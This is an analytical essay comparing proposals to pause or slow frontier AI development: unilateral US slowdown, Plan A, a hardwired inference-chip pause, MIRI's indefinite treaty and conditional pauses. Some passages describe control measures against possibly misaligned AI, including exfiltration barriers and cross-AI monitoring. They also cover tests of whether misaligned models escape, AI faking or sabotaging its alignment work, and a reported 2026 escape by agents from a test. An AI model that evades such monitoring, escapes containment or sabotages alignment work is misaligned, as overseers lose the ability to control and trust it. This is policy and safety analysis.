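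So far, though, the American advantage in speed has not produced a growing lead. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have been about seven months behind on average. If American companies do research much faster, Chinese companies must be making up the difference by copying, and they would keep copying if the American companies slowed down. Parrack's 11 months therefore depend on the United States stopping most of the copying. He also considers a case in which China pools its computing power in one project while American companies keep competing. The comparison between individual companies would then no longer hold.

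Parrack adds that a slower pace might cause no net delay, because OpenAI has already lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. This argument applies to delays that careful work would have prevented, but it can't justify a slowdown of one or two years, which would be much longer than the setbacks it avoided.

Companies have begun to make copying harder by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that hiding the reasoning protects coding agents less, because customers can still see the files an agent changes and the commands it runs, and a Chinese company can test whether the code works before training on it. Copying may therefore remain easiest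 in the field that matters most for automating AI research. Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges to Chinese distillers in one disclosure, and about 13 million of them came from a campaign that focused on coding agents.

Amodei wants democracies to have a lead "as large as possible" and supports tighter controls on chips and distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. If these measures worked completely and the estimate of a 13-to-14-month lead is right, the United States could slow down by itself for slightly more than one year. That would be enough for the lower end of Amodei's request and of Plan B. The three-year upper end of Plan B would need a lead almost three times as long.

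Greenblatt and Larsen suggest using AI to gain more time. It could help design ways to verify agreements, or demonstrate its own dangers clearly enough that governments become willing to slow down. It could also develop weapons that strengthen the leading country's position, which would be dangerous if the AI were misaligned. Lifland wants the United States to start by pausing as soon as possible, rather than by relying on its lead. The pause would show China that the United States is serious, and the United States would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

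## Ten-year slowdowns

No country leads the others by close to ten years, so a slowdown of that length needs an agreement between rivals. Under two proposals from 2026, the United States and China would slow down together for about a decade. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, companies keep training stronger models, but only as fast as both governments allow. In the second proposal, the hardwired pause, companies stop training frontier models, and factories stop making the chips that could train new ones.

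### The stages of Plan A

The AI Futures Project starts from the view that people cannot prevent superintelligence for good but can delay it until the world is ready, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July. Its Plan A, which it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction, is a year-by-year scenario in which the American government acts wisely and every other government pursues its own interests. In the scenario, a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026) reports that the authors give their plan only a 3–15% chance of happening.

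In Gan's summary, the two countries make their deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040. The deal lasts about 11 years but delays superintelligence by ten, because superintelligence would otherwise have arrived a year after the deal began.

| Period | AI development | Main safety work | What allows the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | Companies stop training new models | Registering chips and building monitoring tools | Each side can check the other's data centres |
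| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a ceiling on capability together | Preparing to control human-level AI | Agreement between governments |
| From 2035 | A pause at the level of top human experts | Alignment research, mostly by AI | Great confidence that the AI is aligned |
| From about 2040 | Aligned AI takes over some powers of government | Aligning superintelligence | The aligned AI's judgement that it is safe |

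In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains that the deal begins with chips because governments can count them. Only a few companies design AI chips, and few factories can make them. Most existing chips are in data centres too large to hide, and inspectors can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project expects the two countries to find 98.5% of existing chips and move them into registered data centres that the other side can inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to develop.

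The initial stop is meant to be temporary. In its proposal for pacing American companies, the AI Futures Project also treats a full pause as a stopgap, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to run models for customers.

When training resumes, both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate, and people all over the world can use the resulting models. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how the two countries decide what to allow. Each lets the other see all its AI research, and if one objects to a piece of research, they negotiate and may agree to ban it. A critic complained that this gives the deal very little structure. Replying for the AI Futures Project, one of the scenario's authors said they would welcome a better design, but that even governments muddling through case by case would be a big improvement on the present. That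 may be true, but the deal still leaves the most important decision, when to raise the ceiling, to whatever the two governments can agree on at the time.

Even during this slowdown, the economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would do paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

At the 2035 pause in Alexander's account, people can't be sure that the AI is aligned. They rely mainly on control, meaning security that should hold even if the AI works against them. The data centres' connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the AI does and report suspicious behaviour to people. Researchers also create some misaligned models under especially tight security, to see what such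 models do and whether they could escape. Alexander thinks these measures could contain an AI as capable as top human experts but would fail against superintelligence, which is why the pause comes at this point.

The first research task is to make the AI trustworthy enough that it doesn't fake or sabotage its own alignment work. After that, it could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, it would replace today's systems with more mathematical ones that people could prove to be safe. Meanwhile, people would debate which values AI should have and how far it should obey governments.

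Alexander gives this stage about ten years, but Gan's dates leave only five. The difference may not matter much for work that billions of AI systems can share, but it matters more for the debate about values, because people have to take part in that debate and AI cannot make them change their minds ten times as fast.

In the scenario, the aligned AI gets the final say over a few dangerous powers around 2040, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to run everyday policy. The AI still shouldn't race to superintelligence, which is harder to make safe. It starts work on superintelligence soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is just for the sake of the story. If the AI said it needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give it until 2100.

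### Why Plan A doesn't go slower

A lower ceiling would give researchers more time at every level of capability. The AI Futures Project's main argument against it is that the deal could collapse. Alexander points out that the START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A second danger is a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Eventually, better chips and methods might let people train dangerous AI on hardware that a university might own, and inspectors could then no longer enforce a deal.

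Every year of slowdown therefore uses up part of the deal's expected lifetime. The authors want to spend a year only if safety research gains on capability in that time. If researchers can already control today's models and the next level up, another year at the present level adds little safety and leaves one year less for the level where control is about to fail. As with a company's short lead, a year is worth more at that level because stronger AI gets more research done.

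This reasoning depends on stronger models helping safety research more than they add danger. If they don't, or if the deal is very stable, stopping completely would be better. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors concedes that a complete stop is a serious proposal and might be better than Plan A.

### If the deal breaks down

The authors expect the race to restart if the deal collapses. Plan A could make that race faster, because both countries keep building data centres throughout the slowdown. If computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year pause. A country that left the deal after four years would have about 250 times as much computing power as it had when the pause began.

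The scenario's solution is for each country to build its new data centres where its rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal ended, the United States and Canada would move to take the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its chips before they got there. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction, and admit that building so many data centres is a good idea only if the destruction is reliable. It might not be, because destroying the chips would be ruinous in an economy where AI does nearly all the work. The prospect of ruin gives both governments a strong reason to keep to the deal, but it also makes the threat less believable.

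Gan's model gives a more specific reason to doubt the final pause. In the model, governments cooperate only as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from the agreement. As computing power grows, a country that cheats can get ahead faster, so the monitoring has to improve and costs more. In Gan's main example, cooperation stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Cooperation lasts 25.5 months if both countries also do matched safety research that the other can verify, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never starts.

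All of these are far short of five years, but the exact numbers depend on payoffs that Gan assumed. Open research and data centres on foreign soil should make monitoring cheaper than in his example. But Plan A keeps the two countries level. He finds that this makes deterrence harder, because a country that cheats doesn't have to catch up before pulling ahead.

### Objections to Plan A

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks that researchers will probably discover a far more efficient way to train AI, which would make limits on data centres useless. He would forbid researchers to publish their methods, as the American government has restricted what experts may publish about military radar. An author replied that Plan A already tries to slow such progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another reader asked what would happen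 if only the two governments knew of an extremely efficient method. Each could then run superintelligence without the other being able to check, so secrecy might delay the discovery but wouldn't preserve the deal after it.

A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* doubts that the pause could hold. He thinks that millions of AI systems as good as top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. Plan A relies on inspectors to stop anyone from training superintelligence, whatever these systems discover. But people and AIs doing alignment research also learn how minds work, and some of that knowledge would help a secret project make better use of its hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a project would take more than a decade. This estimate is therefore among the plan's most important and hardest to check.

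In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one author agrees with a critic that it may be very difficult to make AI good enough at philosophy to be trusted with the future, and regrets not having thought about this more carefully. The author hopes many people will make progress on it during the years when they have access to roughly human-level AI. This kind of work would suffer most if the pause lasted five years instead of ten.

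An employee of Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, would rather restrict the supply of computing power and let methods improve. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave fewer chips available if the race resumed. The hardwired pause goes further in the same direction.

### How the hardwired pause works

More than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed the hardwired pause in a working paper in October 2026. Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarise it in a newspaper article, which appeared in English in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. They conclude that a worldwide pause on frontier training is feasible and could last a decade or more.

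Training a model repeatedly changes its weights, while inference, which means running a finished model, leaves them unchanged. An inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs, so it can run a model for customers quickly but is of no practical use for training a new frontier model. Some chips go further and have the weights of one approved model built into their circuits.

Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Governments would register the existing training chips and check that nobody was using them for training. The old chips would go out of service as the new ones came into use. After that, a country that wanted to race again would first have to manufacture new training chips. Under Plan A, by contrast, the stock of chips that a race could use grows every year.

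Customers could keep using today's models. Chips built for a single model make little commercial sense now because companies replace models so quickly, but a pause would solve that problem.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inference-only chips as moderately feasible and estimates that they would take one to four years. It warns that people could probably adapt some of today's inference chips for training easily, so designers would have to make the new ones especially bad at it. Inspectors would also have to check what chip factories produce, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests visiting them to confirm that they make only authorised designs. Until enough of the new chips exist, the pause would rely on counting and watching the old ones, so it would be easiest to break in its first few years.

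### Why it might last ten years

The authors are confident mainly because so few companies can make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing them, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new chips.

Cheating would also have to happen on an enormous scale. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian, who co-wrote the paper, says that training OpenAI's Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. Anyone cheating would have to use that many chips for training while pretending to use them for something else. Fithian says chips also leave a long paper trail, since companies that buy them report the cost to reduce their taxes. He says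 all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

But the number of chips a cheat needs falls as training methods improve. Suppose that training Astra took five months on 100,000 chips, and that a country with a million chips hides 15,000 of them, or 1.5%, the share that inspectors might miss under Plan A. The table shows how soon those hidden chips could train a model in five months, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The last column is for a model that would need ten times as much computation as Astra with today's methods.

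| Training efficiency doubles every | Secret chips can match Astra after | Secret chips can train the larger model after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.8 years | 4 years |
| 24 months | 5.5 years | 12 years |
| 80 months | 18 years | 40 years |

The first row uses the recent rate that Carlsmith cites. The last row uses a guess from a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, who estimated that about 90% of progress in methods depends on having a lot of computing power. If a pause removed all of that progress, the remaining progress would double efficiency only once every 80 months.

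Matching Astra would not help a cheat much, because everyone could already use models of that quality, so the larger model is the better test. In this example, the pause protects against the larger model for ten years only if efficiency doubles no faster than about every 20 months, or 40% of the recent rate. Researchers' progress might well slow that much without large computers, unless existing AI helps them find better methods.

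Some training could continue legally. One proposal is to create "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training chips for declared work that others can inspect. These sites could keep medical and scientific AI research going, and safety researchers would need them too. But a more efficient training method found there would make cheating easier everywhere else, so the people running the sites would have to decide which results to publish.

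### Objections to the hardwired pause

The pause would hold back AI, which the authors say is its purpose, and they argue that the preserves would limit the loss to science. They think China and the United States could be deterred from cheating because each would be watching the other year after year, and a government that cheated could lose more when the agreement broke down than it had gained. This deterrent works only if governments care about the long run, and the authors admit that leaders in both countries may lack the patience.

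Fithian acknowledges that a country outside the agreement could build its own supply chain. The pause could slow such a country down a lot, but the paper's ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China take part. Each would pause only if it could verify that the other had done the same, and Fithian says the verification tools will probably take time to become reliable. The plan also needs a nearly complete count of existing chips. Governments would have to stop the companies that own the approved models from exploiting their position, because nobody could train a competing model.

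The philosopher Wesley Holliday, another coauthor, thinks political will may be the hardest part. He expects this could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks crippled important infrastructure.

AI could also become more capable during the pause, because without any further training, companies could run more copies of an approved model, let it think for longer or give it better tools. If Astra or a similar model is already dangerous when used in these ways, a hardwired pause would leave the danger in place for ten years. Chips with built-in weights could make the danger worse, since people could not correct a fault in the model without replacing the chips.

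### What researchers could do under each plan

Some safety research needs increasingly capable models. Researchers have to test an alignment method at each new level of capability to find out whether it still works, and Plan A lets them do this. In a hardwired pause, they could spend ten years perfecting a method on models like Astra and still not know whether it would work on the next model.

Interpretability and safety testing could benefit from either plan. A hardwired pause has an advantage, because researchers could study the same few models for ten years instead of starting again every few months. But much empirical alignment research consists of training models in different ways, so it would depend on access to the scientific preserves. A chip with built-in weights may also make it hard for researchers to look inside the model or change it. If the designers of the pause don't provide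 suitable hardware, they could stop much of the safety research that the pause is supposed to allow.

Theorists need much less computing power. The reader who wanted to restrict publishing argues that computing power is basically useless for the theoretical alignment work he favours, and probably will be for a few more decades, so he would be glad to see fewer chips. For these researchers, the two plans differ mainly in how much AI could help with their work.

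A rough calculation shows how large that difference could be. It assumes, as in the earlier worked example, that powerful AI is three years away and that each plan delays it by ten. Existing AI doubles the speed of research under both plans. For the last five years of Plan A, AI as good as top experts makes research ten times as fast as people working alone. The last two columns give the chance that an agenda finishes in time.

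| Development | Research-years available | Ten-year agenda | 25-year agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 6 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Stopped for ten years | 26 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Slowed for ten years | 66 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Both plans help a great deal. The ten-year agenda will probably finish under either plan, so stronger AI adds only 11 percentage points to its chance of success, compared with 37 points for the 25-year agenda. If the stronger AI made research only five times as fast, the 25-year agenda's chance under Plan A would be 0.73, still well above 0.52.

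Using stronger AI for five years carries a risk of about 1%, at Kwa's illustrative rate of 0.2% a year. At that rate, Plan A is the better choice for the 25-year agenda if finishing the agenda would cut the risk of catastrophe by more than about 3 percentage points. At 1% a year, Kwa's rate for the next generation of AI, finishing would have to cut the risk by about 13 points. For the ten-year agenda, the two thresholds are about 9 and 46 points. So someone who thinks ten years of ordinary research would probably solve alignment has much less reason to accept the dangers of Plan A than someone who thinks it would take 25.

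One argument for both plans is that they allow time to build institutions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, wants the decade partly to spread AI's benefits and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. Under Plan A, the institutions would have to work almost immediately, because governments would face a new decision each time somebody wanted to raise the ceiling. A hardwired pause would give governments years to prepare for the first such decision, but they would have had no practice in making one.

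Neither plan would help human cognitive enhancement much, because it needs longer than ten years. A reader asked why the scenario's version of a complete stop left it out, and argued that enhancing people was the best use of a longer delay. The author who replied doubted that this would necessarily make AI safer, because smarter people might build superintelligence faster. He also thought it almost impossible to raise the whole population's intelligence substantially in less than 30 years.

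## Bans with no end date

Some people think alignment depends on research programmes that need thirty years. A ten-year slowdown would be too short for these, so they want a ban that stays in force until the work succeeds. None of the four proposals in this table has an end date.

| Proposal | What would lift the ban | Who would decide | Expected length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's moratorium, 2023 | A way to build superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone | Not specified | Perhaps 30 years or more |
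| Treaty for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 2025 | An amendment, with no set safety test | Every member country | No estimate |
| US–China draft agreement, 2025 | Proven alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | The United States and China | Possibly decades |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Not specified | No estimate |

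### Yudkowsky's moratorium and the book's treaty

Yudkowsky (2023) responded to the six-month letter in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, writing that such a pause would be better than none but that the letter asked for too little. He thinks researchers must get superintelligence right the first time, because a failed attempt would leave nobody alive to learn from it and try again, as people usually do after a failure.

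Yudkowsky based his estimate on the history of AI. More than 60 years passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could reasonably take at least half as long. The comparison is loose. For most of those 60 years, few people worked on AI and their computers were slow, so a large and well-funded field might need less time. But AI researchers could also build thousands of systems that failed without disastrous consequences.

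In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Members of Congress and others asked them for concrete proposals. According to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote one in response.

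*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would create an International Superintelligence Agency, whose council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. Two-thirds of the council could allow larger training runs for purposes such as safety tests or medicine. A simple majority could change the general limits on training if the agency's staff proposed the change. Since ten members make a quorum, six votes could be enough to change those limits.

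Ending the ban would need an amendment that no member country rejects, so a single government could keep the ban in force for the whole world. Six governments could still weaken it a great deal by raising the limits.

### What the US–China agreement would forbid

Later in 2025, MIRI's team turned this treaty into the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. The team replaced the central agency with a smaller technical body and left most of the checking to American and Chinese intelligence services, according to a reply under *New report*, the post that announced the agreement.

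Besides banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations, the agreement would ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Otherwise companies could keep improving the models they already had. Runs above 10²² would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building. Running at half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and four years to reach 10²⁴. Less precise arithmetic could halve those times.

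The agreement would also restrict research on better AI chips, on training methods that spread the work over many small sites, and on anything else that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Officials would decide which restricted research to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited kind. Replying to a question under *New report*, MIRI's team said it had no good answers yet about the details.

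Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think a long ban cannot work without it. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, inspectors have to lower the 16-chip limit just as fast to keep the same protection, and the limit would reach a single chip in two and a half years. If the ban slowed progress to a tenth of that rate, the limit would take 25 years to fall that far.

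The largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the maximum in the original agreement, and caused no catastrophe, so one commenter thought the limits were too strict. But at the usual rate of progress in methods, a legal training run could match those models in under six years. At a tenth of that rate, it would take 57 years. A ban lasting decades therefore has to stop nearly all progress in methods, and a single breakthrough could undo much of the slowdown. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of seven.

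Enforcement might be possible because few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. A few people trying a completely different approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

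The agreement was also designed for the models of 2025. Scher and colleagues thought that nobody could get much closer to superintelligence just by running those models, so inspectors would only have to look for forbidden training. They warn that once AI can automate much of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use existing models, which is harder. By 2026 AI agents could do some alignment research, so a ban that started now might need such controls from the start.

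### Review, withdrawal and ending

The agreement would have no end date, with a review conference every three years. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would require one at least once a year. As long as the United States and China are the only members of the governing council, they could change or end the agreement together without anyone else's consent.

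Either country could also leave with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, other countries could still use sanctions, sabotage or military strikes if it tried to build superintelligence. Neither country seems likely to accept this once it has decided to leave. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept developing its weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the two countries could install switches in each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips.

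Scher and colleagues would want alignment solved before the ban ends, along with strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. They suggest that leaders might add conditions about unemployment or concentrated power. But the agreement's articles on revision and duration don't include any of these suggested conditions, so the two governments could lift the ban before meeting any of them or keep it after meeting them all.

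*New report* argues for a ban lasting decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders can end a long ban early if the problem turns out to be easy. A commenter accepts that the world might need decades but objects that the paper sometimes treats this as certain. This matters for research because if alignment might take only eight years, finishing in six is worth a lot, and a ban that slows the fastest kinds of research could be a mistake.

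### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the six-month letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. Under the one-sentence statement, which the institute printed in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the ban would end only when scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supported building it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

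The signatories included Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By the time of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates. Such different people could agree partly because the text is short and doesn't define which activities must stop before AI becomes superintelligent. Scher and colleagues present their agreement as one way to put the Statement into practice, but someone could sign the Statement and still think the agreement's training limits are far too low.

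Scientists are far from a consensus. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents, drawn from top AI conferences, saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The Statement doesn't specify how far that share would have to fall, or who would count as a scientist.

The public would also have to change its mind. *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the present fast, unregulated development. A safety proof might satisfy many of the 64%. But people could also reject superintelligence because they feared for their jobs, and the ban would then continue after scientists had solved the safety problem.

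### Waiting for cleverer researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is probably solvable, but far beyond what today's researchers could get right on the first critical try. They suggest in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* that smarter people might manage it. *Why would making humans smarter help?* describes enhancing human intelligence as the most promising of several routes that don't rely on advanced AI, though they are very unsure that it would work. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) interprets Yudkowsky's plan as requiring someone to delay AI first.

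The table gives a rough estimate of how many years enhanced children would have for research, which shows why the delay has to be so long. It assumes that they are born as soon as the method works, that they become active researchers at 20 (the low end of the estimate quoted earlier), and that superintelligence arrives as soon as the ban ends.

| Time until the method works | 10-year ban | 30-year ban | 40-year ban | 50-year ban |
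|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Even Yudkowsky's 30 years would be enough only if the method worked very soon. Enhancing adults could avoid the 20-year wait for enhanced children to grow up. *SFF's HSEE grant round*, about the Survival and Flourishing Fund's funding round for human enhancement, lists brain interfaces and gene editing in the brain among the possible projects, and these might work on adults. Nobody has reliable estimates of how long any of the methods would take. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* compares them in a table, but its author repeatedly points out that the numbers are made up.

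It is also unclear whether smarter people would make the world safer. *HIA and X-risk part 1* argues that making people less intelligent would surely not reduce the risk of extinction, and that today's level is unlikely to be exactly the safest, so raising it would probably help. The first claim is doubtful, because less intelligent people might never have built dangerous AI. A ban would partly address this worry, because as long as the ban held, it would stop the enhanced people from building superintelligence early.

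*The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025) objects that people with IQs of 300 or more would effectively be a new species, and that making sure they shared our values would be harder than aligning AI. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. This is fairly convincing for people only somewhat smarter than today's best researchers, but less so for people with IQs of 300. A commenter on *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* thinks an IQ that high would require changes to other parts of human nature. A comment on *New cause area* proposes making AI safe first and then using it to enhance people quickly and safely, but that doesn't help someone who thinks today's researchers cannot make AI safe.

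### Theory and new designs

A ban lasting decades would also help research on the theory of agents. In the earlier example, where powerful AI is three years away, an agenda with a median completion time of 25 years has a 2% chance of finishing in time if a pause adds two years. A ten-year pause raises the chance to 21%, and a thirty-year pause raises it to 64%. Soares's model is stricter because it includes steps that take 25 years each, and a ten-year ban would leave all of them unfinished.

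If AI doubled the speed of research, as in the previous section's calculation, a ten-year ban would give this agenda a 52% chance. So theoretical research with good help from AI needs a much shorter ban than a programme that has to wait for children to grow up.

Researchers could also use the time to replace today's AI with a design that is easier to make safe. Scher and colleagues point out that a modern model's behaviour emerges from training instead of being written by hand. Training sets hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can adjust them directly to give the model a chosen goal. MIRI wants the ban to allow research into the safe design of superhuman minds. But a new design would start decades behind, and if the ban ended before the design caught up, companies would have a strong reason to return to the methods they already knew.

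The ban could also hinder this work. The book's treaty would restrict all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning. The later agreement would restrict such research only where it brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, but a design good enough to replace today's AI would probably do at least one of these. Scher and colleagues fear that other approaches would need far less computing power. If so, a successful prototype could let a secret project get around the ban. Researchers would therefore need official permission, and probably a secure place to work.

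### Whether the ban would stop safety experiments

In the comments on *New report*, a supporter of Plan A argues that a ban on AI research would badly slow alignment research, which needs money, talented people, computing power and capable models to study, as well as serial time. He would rather let researchers work with the strongest models that people can safely control.

The agreement's limits would still allow many small experiments. A university with 16 H100s could retrain a model for two weeks without asking permission, as long as it used no prohibited methods. Runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list. The ban on better training methods could also cover safety research, because some methods, such as training models on people's ratings, improve both safety and capability.

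A defender of the ban replies that researchers could apply for exceptions. If a government safety team needed more computing power for an experiment, an independent panel could confirm the need, and the international body could provide a data centre. This would work for a few large projects with clear aims, but less well for exploratory research, because researchers would have to justify each idea before knowing whether it was any good. American and Chinese officials would both have to approve each exception, and either could suspect that an experiment was really meant to improve the other side's AI.

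The defender also thinks that by the time countries agree on anything, AI will already be about as capable as it can safely be. If so, researchers would lose little by not having stronger models. The prediction was a guess in 2025, but it has looked more plausible since OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in 2026.

### Whether anyone would keep paying

A ban makes AI less frightening, so governments and donors may lose interest in the research that was supposed to end the ban. AI companies would also have less reason to employ safety researchers if they could not build new models. The defender of the ban expects governments and armed forces to keep working on the problem, but neither draft guarantees much money for that work. The book's treaty would require member countries to pay for the agency's regular budget, but their contributions to safety research would be voluntary.

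If funding fell by 5% a year, a 30-year ban would produce only about as much research as 16 years at the original level. If it fell by 10% a year, even a permanent ban would produce no more than ten years' worth. Such cuts would hurt enhancement research most, since it needs laboratories and long medical trials. Theory is cheaper, and a few people working steadily for 25 years might make most of the progress that is possible.

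Scher and colleagues mention as a precedent a centre that governments set up in Moscow in 1994 to give Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work, so that they wouldn't sell their skills to countries that wanted weapons. A similar fund could employ AI researchers whose work had become illegal, and some of them could work on alignment. Governments would have to commit the money when they signed, to protect the research from fading interest.

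### Whether the ban would ever end

A ban with no end date continues unless somebody acts to end it. That protects slow research from impatient politicians, but it could also keep the ban in place after it has stopped being useful, while people go without the benefits of safe AI. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles also had no end date, but the United States withdrew after 32 years. The supporter of Plan A reports that long AI bans often break down in the war games he has taken part in.

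He also complains that MIRI has no good plan for ending its ban, because the ban would slow the practical research that could show when AI is safe enough to continue. The defender answers that MIRI's leaders would regard never building superintelligence as a catastrophe. The defender adds that an international body could judge safety cases once researchers had produced convincing ones, and that people in 20 or 30 years will know better than anyone today what to ask for. The supporter replies that a body which approves new AI step by step is running Plan A. The two proposals may therefore end the same way and differ mainly in what researchers are allowed to learn before the first approval.

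The powers needed to enforce a ban could also outlast the danger. Governments would track AI researchers' jobs and inspect private data centres for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they think the present race is worse because it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer a ban to an unrestrained race, but a much weaker reason to prefer an indefinite ban to a ten-year slowdown, which would also restrain the race and would give governments these powers for less time.

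To keep a ban from becoming permanent, the two countries could let it lapse unless both voted to renew it at each three-year review. But then either country could end the ban by refusing to renew it, without giving a year's notice or giving up any chips. Researchers could never count on the ban lasting more than another three years, and a programme that has to wait for children to grow up would need at least six renewals in a row.

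## Halts that end when safety criteria are met

A conditional pause ties both the start and the end of a halt to safety. Developers stop when a model reaches a stated level of danger and resume once stated protections exist. Under a ban with renewal votes, by contrast, governments can end the halt when they lose patience, whether or not AI has become any safer. A conditional pause avoids having to guess in advance how many years the research will take, but someone has to judge when AI has become dangerous and when it is safe to resume.

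### Early versions

In one proposal from the 2023 debate about pausing AI, evaluators would test whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running there on its own. If the model completed 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, its developer would have to stop building more capable models until it could show that the danger would not arise.

Supporters expected a conditional pause to be easier to agree on than a ban on everything stronger than GPT-4. People who disagree about how soon AI will be dangerous can still agree on what to do if it is, and no company has to stop anything it is already doing. Like a surgical pause, a conditional one would start when researchers had stronger models to study and governments had clearer evidence of danger, so supporters thought it might also last longer. Critics replied that countries would also lose more by stopping then,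 since each new model might by that point automate several per cent of a country's economy.

A model that passes the safety test may still become dangerous later, because better tools and further training can add abilities. Evaluators would have to keep testing models that had passed. Developers would have to withdraw any that became dangerous, which isn't possible for models that anyone can download.

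Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, said in 2023 that he would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause. The pause would end when people clearly knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and a new one would begin before the next dangerous step. He thought the whole sequence could take decades. Since few people shared his view of the risks, he supported company policies with pause conditions as a compromise.

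### What the condition does to the length

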